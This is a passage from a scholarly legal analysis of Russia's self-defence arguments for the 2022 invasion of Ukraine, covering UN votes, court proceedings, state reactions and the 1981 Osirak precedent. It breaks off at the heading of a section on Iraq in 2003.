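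The Kremlin's English text applies the word "imminent" to an attack only once, when describing Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. Putin said that Moscow had put off obvious preparations to avoid provoking Germany, had lost millions of lives as a result, and would not make that mistake again. The comparison explains why many Russians might accept the idea of striking first. As a legal argument it works against him, because Germany had massed an invasion force on the Soviet border in 1941, and Russia had massed an army on Ukraine's border in February 2022. Ukraine, rather than Russia, could therefore have claimed anticipatory self-defence that month. Schmitt observes that Russian deployments in Russia, Belarus and the Black Sea were the signs by which lawyers recognise an imminent attack.

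### Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Syria

Putin discussed four Western military campaigns before he turned to Ukraine. The first was NATO's bombing of Belgrade in 1999, which the Security Council had not approved. He said Western states had distorted the Council's decisions on Libya. He called the coalition's operations in Syria, which neither the Syrian government nor the Council had approved, "aggression and intervention". He spent the most time on Iraq, which he said the United States had invaded "without any legal grounds" after presenting false evidence of chemical weapons.

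Putin cited these campaigns as crimes, whereas lawyers usually cite precedents to show that something is permitted. Schmitt reads the passage as evidence for the threat: an alliance that had attacked other countries might attack Russia, so nobody should accept its assurance that it was purely defensive. That inference has some political force, but it supports suspicion of NATO and does not show that NATO was about to attack.

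Putin also used the campaigns to discredit Russia's critics in advance. Green and colleagues concede that many of the campaigns violated the ban on force, that several ended in regime change, and that the states responsible might look hypocritical in condemning Russia. But they argue that earlier breaches cannot excuse a later one, and they quote the European Society of International Law, which called the list "a morally corrupt and irrelevant distraction".

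Putin rejected the invasion of Iraq as a lawful model, so he could not consistently argue that these wars had changed the law and that Russia was now using the freedom others had claimed. That argument would have resembled his reciprocity condition of 2003. He also condemned the Syrian campaign because it lacked both consent and the Council's approval. His own invasion failed the same standard because it had neither Ukraine's consent nor the Council's approval, so Russia's case depended entirely on self-defence.

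### What Russia told the Court

Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice two days after the invasion. It could not sue over the use of force as such, because Russia had not accepted the Court's authority over that question. But both countries had joined the 1948 Genocide Convention, which lets the Court settle disputes about that treaty. Ukraine argued that Russia had invaded on a false claim of genocide.

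Russia did not attend the hearing and sent a letter dated 7 March instead. It told the judges that the operation was based on "the United Nations Charter, its Article 51 and customary international law". It said that Putin's references to genocide had described a "general humanitarian environment" and did not invoke the Convention, and that recognition of the two republics was a separate political act connected with the right of peoples to self-determination.

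This is hard to reconcile with the address attached to the letter, in which Putin said on 24 February that the operation's purpose was to protect people facing "humiliation and genocide". Russia had an obvious reason to change its emphasis, because justifying the war legally by a claim of genocide would have given the Court a basis for hearing the case. Marko Milanović read the letter as a firm denial that genocide had any link to Russia's use of force. Green and colleagues think this goes slightly too far, because Russia did not mention humanitarian intervention in the letter, but they agree that Moscow appeared to retreat from that justification.

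To show the judges its legal basis, Russia quoted the part of the address about having no other option, the republics' appeal for help and Article 51. The "ever mounting" threat from NATO appeared only in the attachment. Russia may have mentioned customary law to leave room for anticipatory self-defence, but it did not develop the point.

### The strongest version of the Russian case

Russia's strongest legal defense starts with the Donbas, where there was actual fighting. On 23 February, Nebenzia cited the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations at the United Nations. This General Assembly text protects the territorial integrity of states whose governments represent the whole people. He said Ukraine's government did not, because it had come to power through an illegitimate coup in 2014 and had responded to its Russian-speaking population with guns and aircraft.

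If Putin was right, the people of Donetsk and Luhansk could form their own states and Russia could recognise them. Ukrainian troops would then have been attacking two neighbouring states rather than suppressing a rebellion. The republics signed treaties of mutual assistance with Russia on 21 February, and the Kremlin released their requests for military aid on 23 February. Collective self-defence requires an attack and a request for help, and on this account Russia had both. A defender may also hit airfields, depots and command posts behind the front line if they support the attack, and Ukraine had these all over the country.

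The NATO argument can also be made more strongly than Putin made it, using the test under which a threat is imminent if a state faces its last chance to act. If American missiles had been placed a few minutes' flight from Moscow, Russia might have had no time to respond to a launch. If Ukraine had joined NATO, any fight over Crimea could have become a war with a nuclear alliance. Russia could therefore argue that early 2022 was its last chance to act at a bearable risk.

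The Russian Association of International Law, the national branch of a worldwide society of lawyers, issued a statement on 4 March 2022 and an English version three days later. Green and colleagues report that the statement followed Putin's arguments extremely closely. It added a further ground, defending the invasion under the Charter's provisions "on the protection of human rights". This suggests a claim of humanitarian intervention, the use of force to stop atrocities against another state's population.

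Adding a humanitarian argument helps Russia's case because people don't need their own state to be victims of atrocities. Russia could claim to be rescuing the inhabitants of the Donbas even if Donetsk and Luhansk had never left Ukraine. Schmitt points out that the United Kingdom maintains that there is a right of humanitarian intervention, so a Western government had accepted the principle the association relied on.

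The association's English text appeared on the day Russia told the Court that genocide was only background, so the government and its most prominent legal defenders were giving different accounts of the same war. The Charter also contains no provision that allows force to protect human rights without the Security Council's approval, and most states and scholars reject the doctrine of humanitarian intervention. Even its supporters require convincing evidence of killing on a very large scale. Green and colleagues note that monitors from the United Nations and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had watched the region for years and reported nothing close to genocide.

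### NATO

NATO had not used force against Russia, and Putin did not claim that it had, so this part of his case fails under the strict reading of Article 51. Schmitt also considers a slightly broader version of that reading, from the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein, which allows a state to respond before the first shot if the enemy has already set an attack in motion. This part of the case fails under that version too, because no NATO operation was in motion.

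The claim also fails under the reading that permits force against an imminent attack. Green and colleagues contrast NATO's "very limited military assets" near its eastern frontier with the roughly 130,000 troops and thousands of tanks that Russia had gathered around Ukraine. The comparison is inexact, because the Russian figure comes from a mid-February newspaper report and Schmitt, their source on NATO's forces, gives no numbers. But exact numbers aren't needed to reject the claim, since Russia had to show that an attack was coming and Putin had described no preparations for one. Green and colleagues add that NATO governments were anxious to stay out of the fighting even after the invasion, and that fear of a clash with Russia had been a major reason for their reluctance to admit Ukraine.

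The remaining argument is that the invasion was Russia's last chance to defend itself. Schmitt helped develop the last-chance test and considers it good law, so his view carries more weight here than that of a lawyer who rejects it. He finds no indication that NATO had decided to attack Russia. Without such a decision, the test was not met, and the invasion was "at best" preventive and "most accurately" pure aggression.

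On 21 February Putin said he had good reason to believe that Ukraine's entry into NATO, and the deployment of NATO facilities there, had "already been decided", though he acknowledged in the same speech that a number of member states were still very sceptical. Even if he was right about membership, this was a decision to station forces, and the test requires a decision to use them. States often put troops and missiles near their rivals without deciding to use them, and Russia itself had just put tens of thousands of soldiers on Ukraine's border while insisting, as it had for weeks, that it did not intend to attack.

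Putin himself gave a further reason to doubt his case. He boasted on 24 February that Russia was one of the most powerful nuclear states, with an advantage in several new weapons, and that any country attacking it directly would face defeat. He may have been exaggerating to deter interference. But a government that believes it is that strong has less reason to think its neighbours are about to attack, and more reason to think it can deter them.

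### Ukraine's own forces

Ukraine had not attacked Russian territory, so Russia's claim again depended on a future attack. Green and colleagues found no credible evidence that Ukraine was planning one. They cite press estimates that Russia had about five times as many armoured fighting vehicles and ten times as many military aircraft as Ukraine, and ask why Ukraine would start a war with a much stronger nuclear power. Ukraine could not have counted on surprise either, because Russian troops were already mobilised along the border.

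Weaker states do sometimes start wars, so the ratios show only that an attack was unlikely. The attacks Putin described were also smaller than a march on Moscow. On 21 February he accused Ukraine of preparing a "blitzkrieg" in the Donbas, and on the 24th he predicted that nationalists would "undoubtedly" bring war to Crimea. The ratios are weaker evidence against attacks of that size, which would have been less absurd for Ukraine to attempt.

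Schmitt noted that Crimea was still legally Ukrainian, since Russia had annexed it by force in 2014. Even assuming it was Russian, he saw no indication that Ukraine had decided to retake it, and the forces needed to do so were not in position.

Putin's main documentary evidence was the military strategy Ukraine adopted in March 2021. He said it was devoted almost entirely to confrontation with Russia, included plans for an underground movement in Crimea and the Donbas, and described a war ending with foreign help. He called this preparation for hostilities. But Russia had already seized part of Ukraine, so any Ukrainian defence plan would have had to concentrate on Russia. The strategy also described how a war might go, which is poor evidence that Ukraine had decided to start one.

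Putin's nuclear allegation was an argument for preventive force. He claimed that Ukraine intended to build nuclear weapons and had Soviet-era know-how and suitable aircraft and missiles. He did not say that Ukraine had a nuclear weapon or was close to making one, and on 24 February he said only that his opponents had gone so far as to "aspire" to acquire nuclear weapons. D’Agostino (2022), in *On Victory Day, Putin points fingers but doesn’t escalate war*, says the claim that Ukraine was seeking them is false. Even if it had been true, the threat would have resembled a missile factory that opens in three years, which a state may destroy only under the preventive reading.

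### Russian citizens in Ukraine

Putin said he was defending "Russia and our people" and promised to put on trial those who had committed crimes against civilians, including Russian citizens. Governments that claim a right to rescue their nationals abroad usually accept three limits, which Green and colleagues take from the British lawyer Humphrey Waldock. The nationals must face an imminent threat of injury, the local government must be unable or unwilling to protect them, and the operation must do no more than protect them. The best-known rescue of this kind is Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda to free hostages.

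The Russian claim meets none of these limits convincingly. Putin spoke of putting people on trial for crimes already committed, which is punishment rather than rescue. Green and colleagues accept that Ukrainian authorities and paramilitary groups had seriously abused people in the Donbas since 2014, as had Russian forces and the separatists. But they doubt there was enough evidence of abuse aimed at Russian citizens in particular, on a scale that could amount to an armed attack on Russia.

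Many of these citizens had also become Russian only recently. Between April 2019 and February 2022, Russia gave fast-track passports to some 720,000 people in eastern Ukraine, and it had done the same in parts of Georgia before the 2008 war. A state may normally choose its own citizens, but the International Court of Justice held in its 1955 *Nottebohm* judgment that other states have to respect that choice only if the person has a genuine connection to the state. Many people in the Donbas might meet this test through ties of language and family, but the suspicion remains that Russia created the population it then claimed to defend. Green and colleagues think that issuing passports en masse could itself count as unlawful intervention.

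### Donetsk and Luhansk

Collective self-defence was Russia's most promising argument because it did not require predicting an attack. But only a state can ask for help in self-defence, so the argument depended on whether Donetsk and Luhansk were states. Schmitt agrees with Green and colleagues that they were not, and that Russia's recognition could not make them states.

Schmitt's reason is that the two republics lacked independence. A state must be able to stand on its own, and lawyers are especially doubtful about entities that a foreign power has created by unlawful force and continues to sustain. In his view, the republics would not have existed without Russia's seizure of Crimea and its support for the insurgents.

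Nebenzia's appeal to self-determination does not fill the gap. Lawyers disagree about whether a mistreated people may ever secede without the state's consent. Green and colleagues say that such a right could at best apply where a government has excluded a people from political life and subjected it to grave and widespread abuse, and that this was not the situation when the fighting began in 2014. Schmitt adds that the right belongs to a distinct people, but Putin had argued in his own writings for years that Russians and Ukrainians were a single people. A defender of Moscow could reply that the inhabitants of the Donbas might be distinct in some narrower sense, but would then have to abandon a central part of Putin's account of Ukraine.

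The two analyses differ over timing. Green and colleagues call it absurd to turn eight years of fighting inside one country into an attack by one state on another simply by recognising the rebels. They also point out that self-defence must follow the attack fairly closely, and that this attack would have to date from 2014. Schmitt thinks timing was the one obstacle Russia could overcome. He reasons that if the republics had been states all along, the fighting of 2014 could count as the original attack, and a serious breach of the ceasefire by Ukraine would have entitled them to resume their defence. He considers the factual claims behind this argument wrong but sees "a chain of legal logic" in it. Schmitt's view of timing seems better, because intermittent fighting had continued into 2022 and a victim of a continuing attack does not lose its right to defend itself by enduring the attack for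 years. But this helps Russia very little, since the whole argument depends on the republics being states.

Consent alone would not have solved the problem for Russia. A government may invite foreign troops to fight on its territory, and some commentators read Putin's remark that the republics had asked for help as a claim of such an invitation. But the invitation, too, must come from a state, and it covers only that state's own territory, so the leaders of Donetsk had no power to invite the Russian army to Kyiv.

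### Was the invasion necessary and proportionate?

Even if one of these threats had been real and close enough, Russia would still have had to show that only force could stop it. Putin pointed to the draft treaties that Russia had sent to the United States and NATO in December 2021. Their core demands were an end to NATO's expansion, no strike weapons on Russia's borders, and a return of NATO's forces and infrastructure in Europe to their 1997 positions. Putin conceded that the replies contained "kernels of rationality" on matters he thought secondary, but he insisted on his demands as a package. Having turned down partial progress, Russia could hardly claim to have exhausted diplomacy. Schmitt notes that talks were continuing and that Russia held the military advantage throughout them.

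Force does not seem to have been necessary in the Donbas either. After recognising the republics, Russia had sent in troops it called peacekeepers, and Schmitt reasons that their presence reduced any threat from Ukraine. Green and colleagues cite indications that few civilians had been killed or injured there in the weeks and months before the invasion.

Proportionality limits the force that each of Putin's justifications could support. Rescuing Russian citizens could have justified an evacuation. Defending the republics might have justified operations in and around the Donbas and, on the strongest version of Russia's argument, strikes on bases further away, but not sending an army towards Kyiv. As for the NATO argument, invading Ukraine did not remove the launch sites in Romania and Poland that Putin had complained about.

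Putin's stated aims were to "demilitarise and denazify" Ukraine. Green and colleagues accept that weakening an enemy's armed forces might be a proportionate answer to a real and imminent attack. They understand "denazify" to mean replacing the government, and none of the threats Putin described required that. He promised on 24 February not to occupy Ukrainian territory, but in the same speech he urged Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms and refuse the orders of a "junta".

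The civilian toll weakens the humanitarian argument further. The UN human rights office counted more than 3,000 civilian deaths in the eastern conflict between 2014 and 2021, about nine-tenths of them in the first two years. By 19 March 2022 it had recorded 847 civilians killed in the invasion and believed the real number was considerably higher. By these figures, the invasion killed more than twice as many civilians in less than four weeks as the conflict it was supposed to end had killed in the previous six years.

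### Justifications added after the invasion

On 9 March the Russian defence ministry announced that its troops in Ukraine had found secret documents showing that Ukraine had planned a large offensive in the Donbas for that month. The ministry's spokesman, Igor Konashenkov, said that the Russian operation had pre-empted the offensive. This was the most specific claim Russia had made that an attack was imminent, as it gave a place and an approximate date.

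These documents came too late to support Russia's case. A state must judge an attack imminent on the evidence it has when it uses force, and Russia said it had found the documents as a result of invading. Green and colleagues remark that the argument requires "either clairvoyance or time travel". When they wrote, nobody had independently verified the documents. If Russian intelligence had known of the plan before 24 February, Moscow could have said so in its notice, and the objection about timing would have been weaker.

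Two days later Russia told the Security Council that Ukraine hosted around thirty biological weapons facilities funded by the United States and NATO. The United States did openly fund biological research in Ukraine, and the claim built on that fact. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the same meeting that the UN knew of no weapons programme there, and Green and colleagues found no evidence of one. Putin had not mentioned the laboratories in the address that served as Russia's notice. Even proof of a secret programme would have established only a capability, not that anyone had decided to use it.

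Putin defended the invasion again on 9 May, at the parade marking the Soviet victory in 1945. He told the soldiers that they were fighting for "our people in Donbass" and for Russia's security (Putin 2022, *Rede des russischen Staatspräsidenten Wladimir Putin zum 77. Jahrestags des Sieges*). He then called the invasion a "pre-emptive strike", in the English wording that D'Agostino quotes, a label Russian officials had been using for hypothetical strikes since at least 2003.

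Other translations are closer to the Russian phrase, *uprezhdayushchy otpor*, in which *otpor* means resistance to an attacker. Ukrainska Pravda's *At Victory Day parade in Russia, Putin calls war “the only possible solution”* (2022) gives "a pre-emptive rebuff against the aggression", and Euronews (2022) gives "preemptively repulsed an aggression". The phrase combines two acts that the law distinguishes, repulsing an attack that has begun and pre-empting one that has not, and Putin was claiming credit for both.

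Putin also described a more definite threat in May than in February, when he had predicted that nationalists would bring war to Crimea. According to Ukrainska Pravda's translation, he now said that "open preparations" had been under way for another operation in the Donbas and for an invasion of "our historic lands, including the Crimea". This was a better legal argument than the one Russia had filed, because the imminence reading requires visible preparations. But he gave no date for the attack, and he again described a danger that "grew with each passing day" and a clash that was bound to come, much as he had in February. The Donbas and Crimea also lay within Ukraine's internationally recognised borders, so a Ukrainian offensive there, however well prepared, would not have been an armed attack on Russia.

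## How states and courts answered the 2022 claim

Under the test in *Nicaragua*, Russia's reading of self-defence could change customary law only if other states came to share it. Governments had to take a position the day after the invasion began. On 25 February 2022, the UN Security Council voted on a draft resolution from the United States and Albania that deplored Russia's "aggression" as a breach of Article 2(4) and demanded that Russian forces leave Ukraine.

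### The votes at the United Nations

According to the record of the UN Security Council's *8979th meeting* (2022), eleven members voted for the draft, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Nebenzia announced the result because Russia held the Council's presidency.

When Nebenzia explained the veto, he left out most of the legal argument he had submitted the day before. He spoke about the shelling of the Donbas, the change of government in Kyiv in 2014 and "denazification", but did not mention NATO or claim self-defence. The only Article 51 he cited is in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions and concerns the protection of civilians in wartime.

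Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, for the first time in forty years. Russia voted against this too, but could not veto it because the decision was procedural. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to adopt resolution ES-11/1, which deplored Russia's aggression "in the strongest terms". Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia.

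A resolution of this kind does not bind states, but their votes and speeches are evidence of what they believe the law requires. Corten and Koutroulis (2023) examined this evidence in detail in *The 2022 Russian intervention in Ukraine*. The table gives the votes they report, including one on Crimea from 2014.

| Date | Body | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | General Assembly | Annexation of Crimea | 100 | 11 | 58 |
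| 25 February 2022 | Security Council (vetoed) | Invasion of Ukraine | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 March 2022 | General Assembly | Invasion of Ukraine | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| 30 September 2022 | Security Council (vetoed) | Annexation of four more Ukrainian regions | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 October 2022 | General Assembly | Annexation of four more Ukrainian regions | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| 14 November 2022 | General Assembly | Reparations from Russia | 94 | 14 | 73 |

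### Reasons for abstaining or voting against

Among the major powers, China came closest to Putin's complaint about NATO. Its ambassador told the Security Council that after "five successive rounds of NATO expansion" Russia's legitimate security aspirations deserved attention. But he wanted negotiations to address them, and said in the same speech that all states' sovereignty and territorial integrity should be respected. India said it regretted that the parties had given up on diplomacy. The United Arab Emirates supported the draft's emphasis on the Charter and five days later voted for the Assembly's resolution.

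Of the 35 states that abstained in the Assembly, 21 gave no explanation. Iran objected that the text was not impartial and that only the Security Council could determine that an act of aggression had occurred. Bangladesh said that states must obey the ban on force "in all circumstances, without exception". Bolivia also abstained, although its delegate listed Ukraine with Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya among the unlawful interventions his country condemned.

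Among the abstainers, Cuba came closest to endorsing Russia's claim of self-defence. It said it was a mistake to ignore Russia's demands for security guarantees and to assume that Russia "would not defend itself in the face of a direct threat". Cuba was describing how Russia could be expected to react and did not say that the law allowed it. In the same speech it opposed the use of force against any state and regretted the "non-observance of legal principles". Corten and Koutroulis reasonably treat the remark about a direct threat as political.

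The governments that voted against the resolution mostly avoided Russia's legal argument as well. Belarus, which had let Russian troops invade from its territory, blamed Ukraine for not carrying out the Minsk agreements, the ceasefire and settlement terms for the Donbas. According to the UN General Assembly record, the Belarusian delegate also accused the United States and its allies of double standards and denied that Belarus had taken part in any unlawful use of force. North Korea called Russia's security demands reasonable. Eritrea objected to sanctions and to "the internationalization of issues".

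Corten and Koutroulis count Syria as the only other state that clearly endorsed Russia's legal case. Its delegate spoke of Russia defending its security and protecting its people "from the threats they face in accordance with the Charter". "Threats" is broader than "armed attack", so Syria may have accepted that a state can use force before an attack. But in that sentence the delegate did not mention NATO or say how near the danger was. In the statements that Corten and Koutroulis collected, no government openly endorsed a right to attack Ukraine because NATO might threaten Russia in the future.

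Several governments rejected the security argument directly. Brazil said that Russia's concerns about the strategic balance in Europe did "not give Russia the right" to threaten another state's territory. Djibouti said that a country with legitimate concerns should use the peaceful means listed in the Charter, such as negotiation and mediation. Ghana read Russia's letter and concluded that Ukraine "presented no immediate threat". Ghana's answer is narrower than Brazil's because it leaves open whether an immediate threat would have justified force.

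### What the reaction did to the law

Corten and Koutroulis follow the method of *Nicaragua* to judge the effect on customary international law. They first separate Russia's legal claims from its political ones, giving most weight to its letters to the Security Council and the International Court of Justice. On that evidence, self-defence was the only legal justification Russia offered. They then read other governments' speeches alongside the votes, because a government may abstain for diplomatic reasons and still regard the invasion as unlawful.

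Zarbiyev, another international lawyer, thinks this approach takes Moscow too seriously. He calls the Russian arguments "demonstrably rubbish justifications" that do not deserve legal analysis. Corten and Koutroulis answer that lawyers would struggle to agree on which justifications fit that description. Their answer is persuasive because if lawyers could ignore implausible justifications, any critic could dismiss an unwelcome precedent by calling its reasoning absurd.

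Self-defence is an established exception to the ban on force, but Russia stretched it by recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine and going to war on their behalf three days later. Corten and Koutroulis compare this with the American recognition of Panama in 1903, when the United States sent its navy to protect Panama's secession from Colombia. They argue that since 1945 a state cannot acquire a right to use force by recognising rebels in another state. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression applies to states whether or not they are recognised. Its drafters were concerned that a government might attack a country and excuse itself by refusing to recognise it, but the wording also covers an attack justified by recognising a breakaway region.

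Russia's argument also uses the same events twice. Moscow cited Ukrainian abuses since 2014 as the reason Donetsk and Luhansk could secede, which means the abuses came before the two became states. It then treated the same abuses as an armed attack on those states, which could only have happened after they existed. Unless the attack and its date are clear, nobody can judge whether Russia's response was necessary or proportionate.

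Other governments rejected the argument's premise that Russia could turn parts of Ukraine into states, many of them even before the invasion began. The Marshall Islands called the idea "a complete farce". In earlier disputes, governments had often complained only that a state had used too much force in self-defence, which can suggest that it had some right to use force. Corten and Koutroulis found no such complaint about the invasion that could imply acceptance of Russia's claim.

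They are less certain about preventive force. They think Putin's talk of an inevitable clash might have been a new legal doctrine or only a statement of policy. Russia did little to clarify this later. After it annexed four more regions in September 2022, it could have claimed to be defending its own territory, but by the end of the year it had sent the Security Council no new notice of self-defence.

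Corten and Koutroulis conclude that the condemnation was broad enough to cover every justification Russia had stated or implied, and that the law on force did not change. Their conclusion is well supported for the argument about Donetsk and Luhansk, which many governments addressed directly, but less so for preventive force. The United States had published its own preventive doctrine in 2002, and it could vote to condemn the invasion simply because it did not believe Russia was in danger. The vote therefore gave preventive force no support, but it did not commit all 141 states to rejecting it in every case. Lehto, writing for the Lieber Institute, similarly thinks the war has not settled the debate over anticipatory self-defence.

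Lehto argues that each country that joined NATO made a sovereign decision to apply, and that such a decision gives no other state a right to intervene. Enlargement alone is therefore not a ground for war, though a state could still defend itself if an enlarged alliance were about to attack it.

### What the courts can decide

The International Court of Justice has dealt with the invasion only through Ukraine's case under the Genocide Convention. On 16 March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations while the case continued. The judges said they were "profoundly concerned" about Russia's use of force and thought it "doubtful" that the Convention allows a state to invade another to stop an alleged genocide. The order was binding, but Russia continued the war.

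Corten and Koutroulis read the order as an implicit but clear condemnation of the invasion. But the order was provisional, and the Court did not decide whether Russia had met the conditions for self-defence. Judge Xue of China pointed out that Russia had never claimed that the Convention authorised its attack.

In its judgment of 2 February 2024, the Court accepted jurisdiction over the request for a declaration that there was no credible evidence Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas. It declined to hear Ukraine's related claims that Russia had violated the Convention by using force, and by recognising Donetsk and Luhansk, on the basis of a false accusation.

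The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent and punish genocide. A state that invades its neighbour after a false accusation of genocide may break the rules on force, but the Court held that it does not thereby break the Convention. Russia has not accepted the Court's authority to rule on its use of force. A ruling for Ukraine would therefore discredit Putin's claim of genocide but would not decide whether Russia had acted in self-defence or whether a future NATO threat could justify force.

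In December 2025 the Court admitted Russian counter-claims that accuse Ukraine of violating the Genocide Convention, and it ordered further written arguments. The counter-claims widen the dispute about genocide but do not give the judges authority to rule on whether the invasion was legal.

Other international courts have faced similar limits. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine, but it ruled under the European Convention on Human Rights, not the Charter's rules on force. Green and colleagues report that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor opened an investigation into war crimes and crimes against humanity after 39 member states asked for one. That court cannot try Russian leaders for the crime of aggression against Ukraine because Russia is not a member and the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, has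 not referred the matter.

In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, signed an agreement to create a special tribunal for the crime of aggression. Its judges could not convict anyone without finding that Russia had committed an act of aggression, so they would have to consider the use of force directly. If a defendant argued that Russia had acted in self-defence, the tribunal would have to rule on that argument, which the International Court of Justice cannot do in Ukraine's case.

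### Whether unpunished breaches weaken the ban

Some lawyers think studying speeches and votes misses the damage to international law. Nico Krisch, whom Green and colleagues quote, warned a week after the invasion that in a system without central enforcement, "the weight of the law is eroded if powerful actors treat it cavalierly". Gabriella Blum and Naz Modirzadeh of Harvard wrote that international law had proved "generally ineffectual" at restraining great powers. On this view, Article 2(4) may remain accepted law and still do little to stop a government with nuclear weapons and a veto.

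The worry that the UN Charter's ban on force no longer holds long predates the war in Ukraine. Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, published *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* in 1970. Lehto, writing for the Lieber Institute, replies that breaking a rule does not change it, in traffic law or in international law. Lehto also cites Ukraine's resistance and the plans for a tribunal and compensation as signs that states still treat the ban as a real constraint.

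Lehto's reply shows that the rule still exists, but Krisch worried about whether it still restrains anyone. The *Nicaragua* method cannot measure this, because under it a government that invades its neighbour and falsely pleads self-defence helps to confirm the rule. Even a series of such invasions could leave the wording of the law unchanged while making other governments less willing to rely on it for protection.

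The voting record offers some support for Krisch. In October 2022, 143 states condemned Russia's annexations, but a month later only 94 voted that Russia should pay for the damage. In February 2025 the Security Council adopted an American text that mourned the loss of life and called for a swift end to the conflict (United Nations, 2025) but did not identify Russia as the aggressor. Five European members abstained. Three years earlier, the United States had proposed the draft that condemned Russia's aggression.

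The two votes suggest that governments were readier to condemn the invasion than to support consequences for it, although the United States, the European Union and others did impose heavy sanctions on Russia. Neither vote shows that governments had come to accept Russia's reading of self-defence. A state may oppose reparations because it fears a precedent, and a mediator may avoid assigning blame to keep both sides talking.

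Resentment at double standards may explain part of this reluctance. Kenya voted to condemn Russia on 25 February 2022, but its ambassador also recalled the intervention in Libya and the turmoil it had caused in the Sahel. Brazil also voted in favour but worried that the word "aggression" might play down earlier attacks to which the Council had not responded as strongly. Corten and Koutroulis conclude that the arguments states once used for their own interventions "may come back to haunt them", and that states would be harder to accuse of hypocrisy if they applied the rules consistently.

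## Russia's objections to American and Israeli first strikes

For more than forty years, Moscow has condemned other states for striking first, often in words that its critics could later use against Russia. In June 1981, the Soviet Union, whose Security Council seat passed to Russia in 1991, condemned Israel's bombing of a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Russian officials repeated much of the Soviet argument when they objected to later strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran.

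### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor under construction near Baghdad. The raid killed several people, including a French technician. Iraq said the reactor was for peaceful research, while Israel said it was part of a weapons programme and claimed self-defence. Noel Dorr, Ireland's ambassador, told the Security Council that this was the first strike of the nuclear age with the stated aim of destroying another country's capacity to develop nuclear weapons. By his account, Israel expected an Iraqi bomb within three to five years. The strike was preventive force because the weapon Israel feared did not yet exist.

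Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, argued that it was absurd to apply the *Caroline* formula to a state facing nuclear destruction. He quoted Humphrey Waldock, the president of the International Court of Justice, who had called it a "travesty" to make a defender wait for "the first and perhaps fatal blow". According to the record of the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), an Iraqi delegate then read out the whole passage, including two conditions that Blum had omitted. Waldock was writing about an attack that was "manifestly imminent", and about a case where United Nations action had failed or come too late. Read in full, the passage supports anticipatory self-defence but not the bombing of an unfinished reactor.

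The Soviet ambassador, Oleg Troyanovsky, had spoken on 15 June. The UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981) records him calling the raid a "direct act of aggression against a sovereign State" and accusing Israel of replacing international law with "the law of the jungle". He said that Israel's legal arguments for preventive war were familiar from the 1930s, when another state, evidently Nazi Germany, had carried out "pre-emptive strikes" until it collapsed under the weight of its crimes. Putin drew a different lesson from Germany in February 2022, when he cited its 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union as an example of the danger of waiting to be attacked.

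Troyanovsky relied mainly on Iraq's sovereignty and on the findings of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He did not discuss Article 51 or ask whether an attack on Israel had been imminent. Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, had reported that they were working satisfactorily. Eklund later told the Council that inspectors had accounted for all the fuel delivered to Osirak, which contained about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He added that to make enough plutonium for a weapon, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium, and that an ordinary visual inspection would have revealed it.

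Blum replied that the inspectors came only a few times a year, gave notice and could look only at what Iraq had declared. He added that all of Osirak's inspectors since 1976 had been Soviet or Hungarian, which would have weakened Troyanovsky's appeal to their findings. The date is doubtful, because Eklund told the Council that the agency first inspected the construction in September 1979. But Blum's general complaint about the safeguards was reasonable, and he could cite a memorandum by three French scientists to support it.

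The inspectors' findings were a good answer to Israel's factual claims, but they cannot settle the legal rule. If a strike is wrong because the inspectors found nothing, a government might infer that a bad report would make it lawful. Dorr avoided this problem by arguing that even if Iraq was secretly building a bomb and meant to use it, Israel was claiming a right of self-defence "against all possible future dangers, subjectively assessed". Iraq could then claim the same right to strike Israel, which many people believed already had nuclear weapons. Mexico's ambassador took the strict reading and called it inadmissible to plead self-defence when no armed attack had taken place.

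On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487* (1981). It condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, told Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats, and recognised every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. It described the attack as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system and considered Iraq entitled to redress. The text quotes Article 2(4) but does not mention self-defence or call the raid aggression.

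The vote was unanimous, but Council members disagreed about why the raid was unlawful. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, said the United States thought Israel had violated the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. This objection concerned necessity and left open whether Israel could lawfully have bombed the reactor once diplomacy had failed. Troyanovsky supported the condemnation and the demand that Israel never repeat the attack, and regretted only that the Council had not imposed sanctions. The Soviet Union thus voted for the view that bombing a nuclear programme under international inspection violates the Charter, and Russia has since relied on that view to defend Iran.

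Both Blum and Kirkpatrick raised the war in Afghanistan, where Soviet troops had been fighting since December 1979. Blum asked how the Council was supposed to react to Soviet protests about aggression while the Soviet Union occupied all of Afghanistan. He said the speeches by Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which Soviet forces had invaded in 1956 and 1968, only reminded Israel that Afghanistan was not the first victim. Troyanovsky replied that Kirkpatrick had distorted events in Afghanistan and that he would not yield to "such a diversionary tactic".

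Troyanovsky was right that Afghanistan had no bearing on whether Israel's raid was lawful. But he gave the Council no reason to think the Soviet Union accepted the rule it was applying to Israel. He also changed the subject himself, devoting much of his speech on 15 June to American arms sales and accusing Washington of encouraging the raid. Kirkpatrick called that accusation false and malicious.

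### Iraq, 2003

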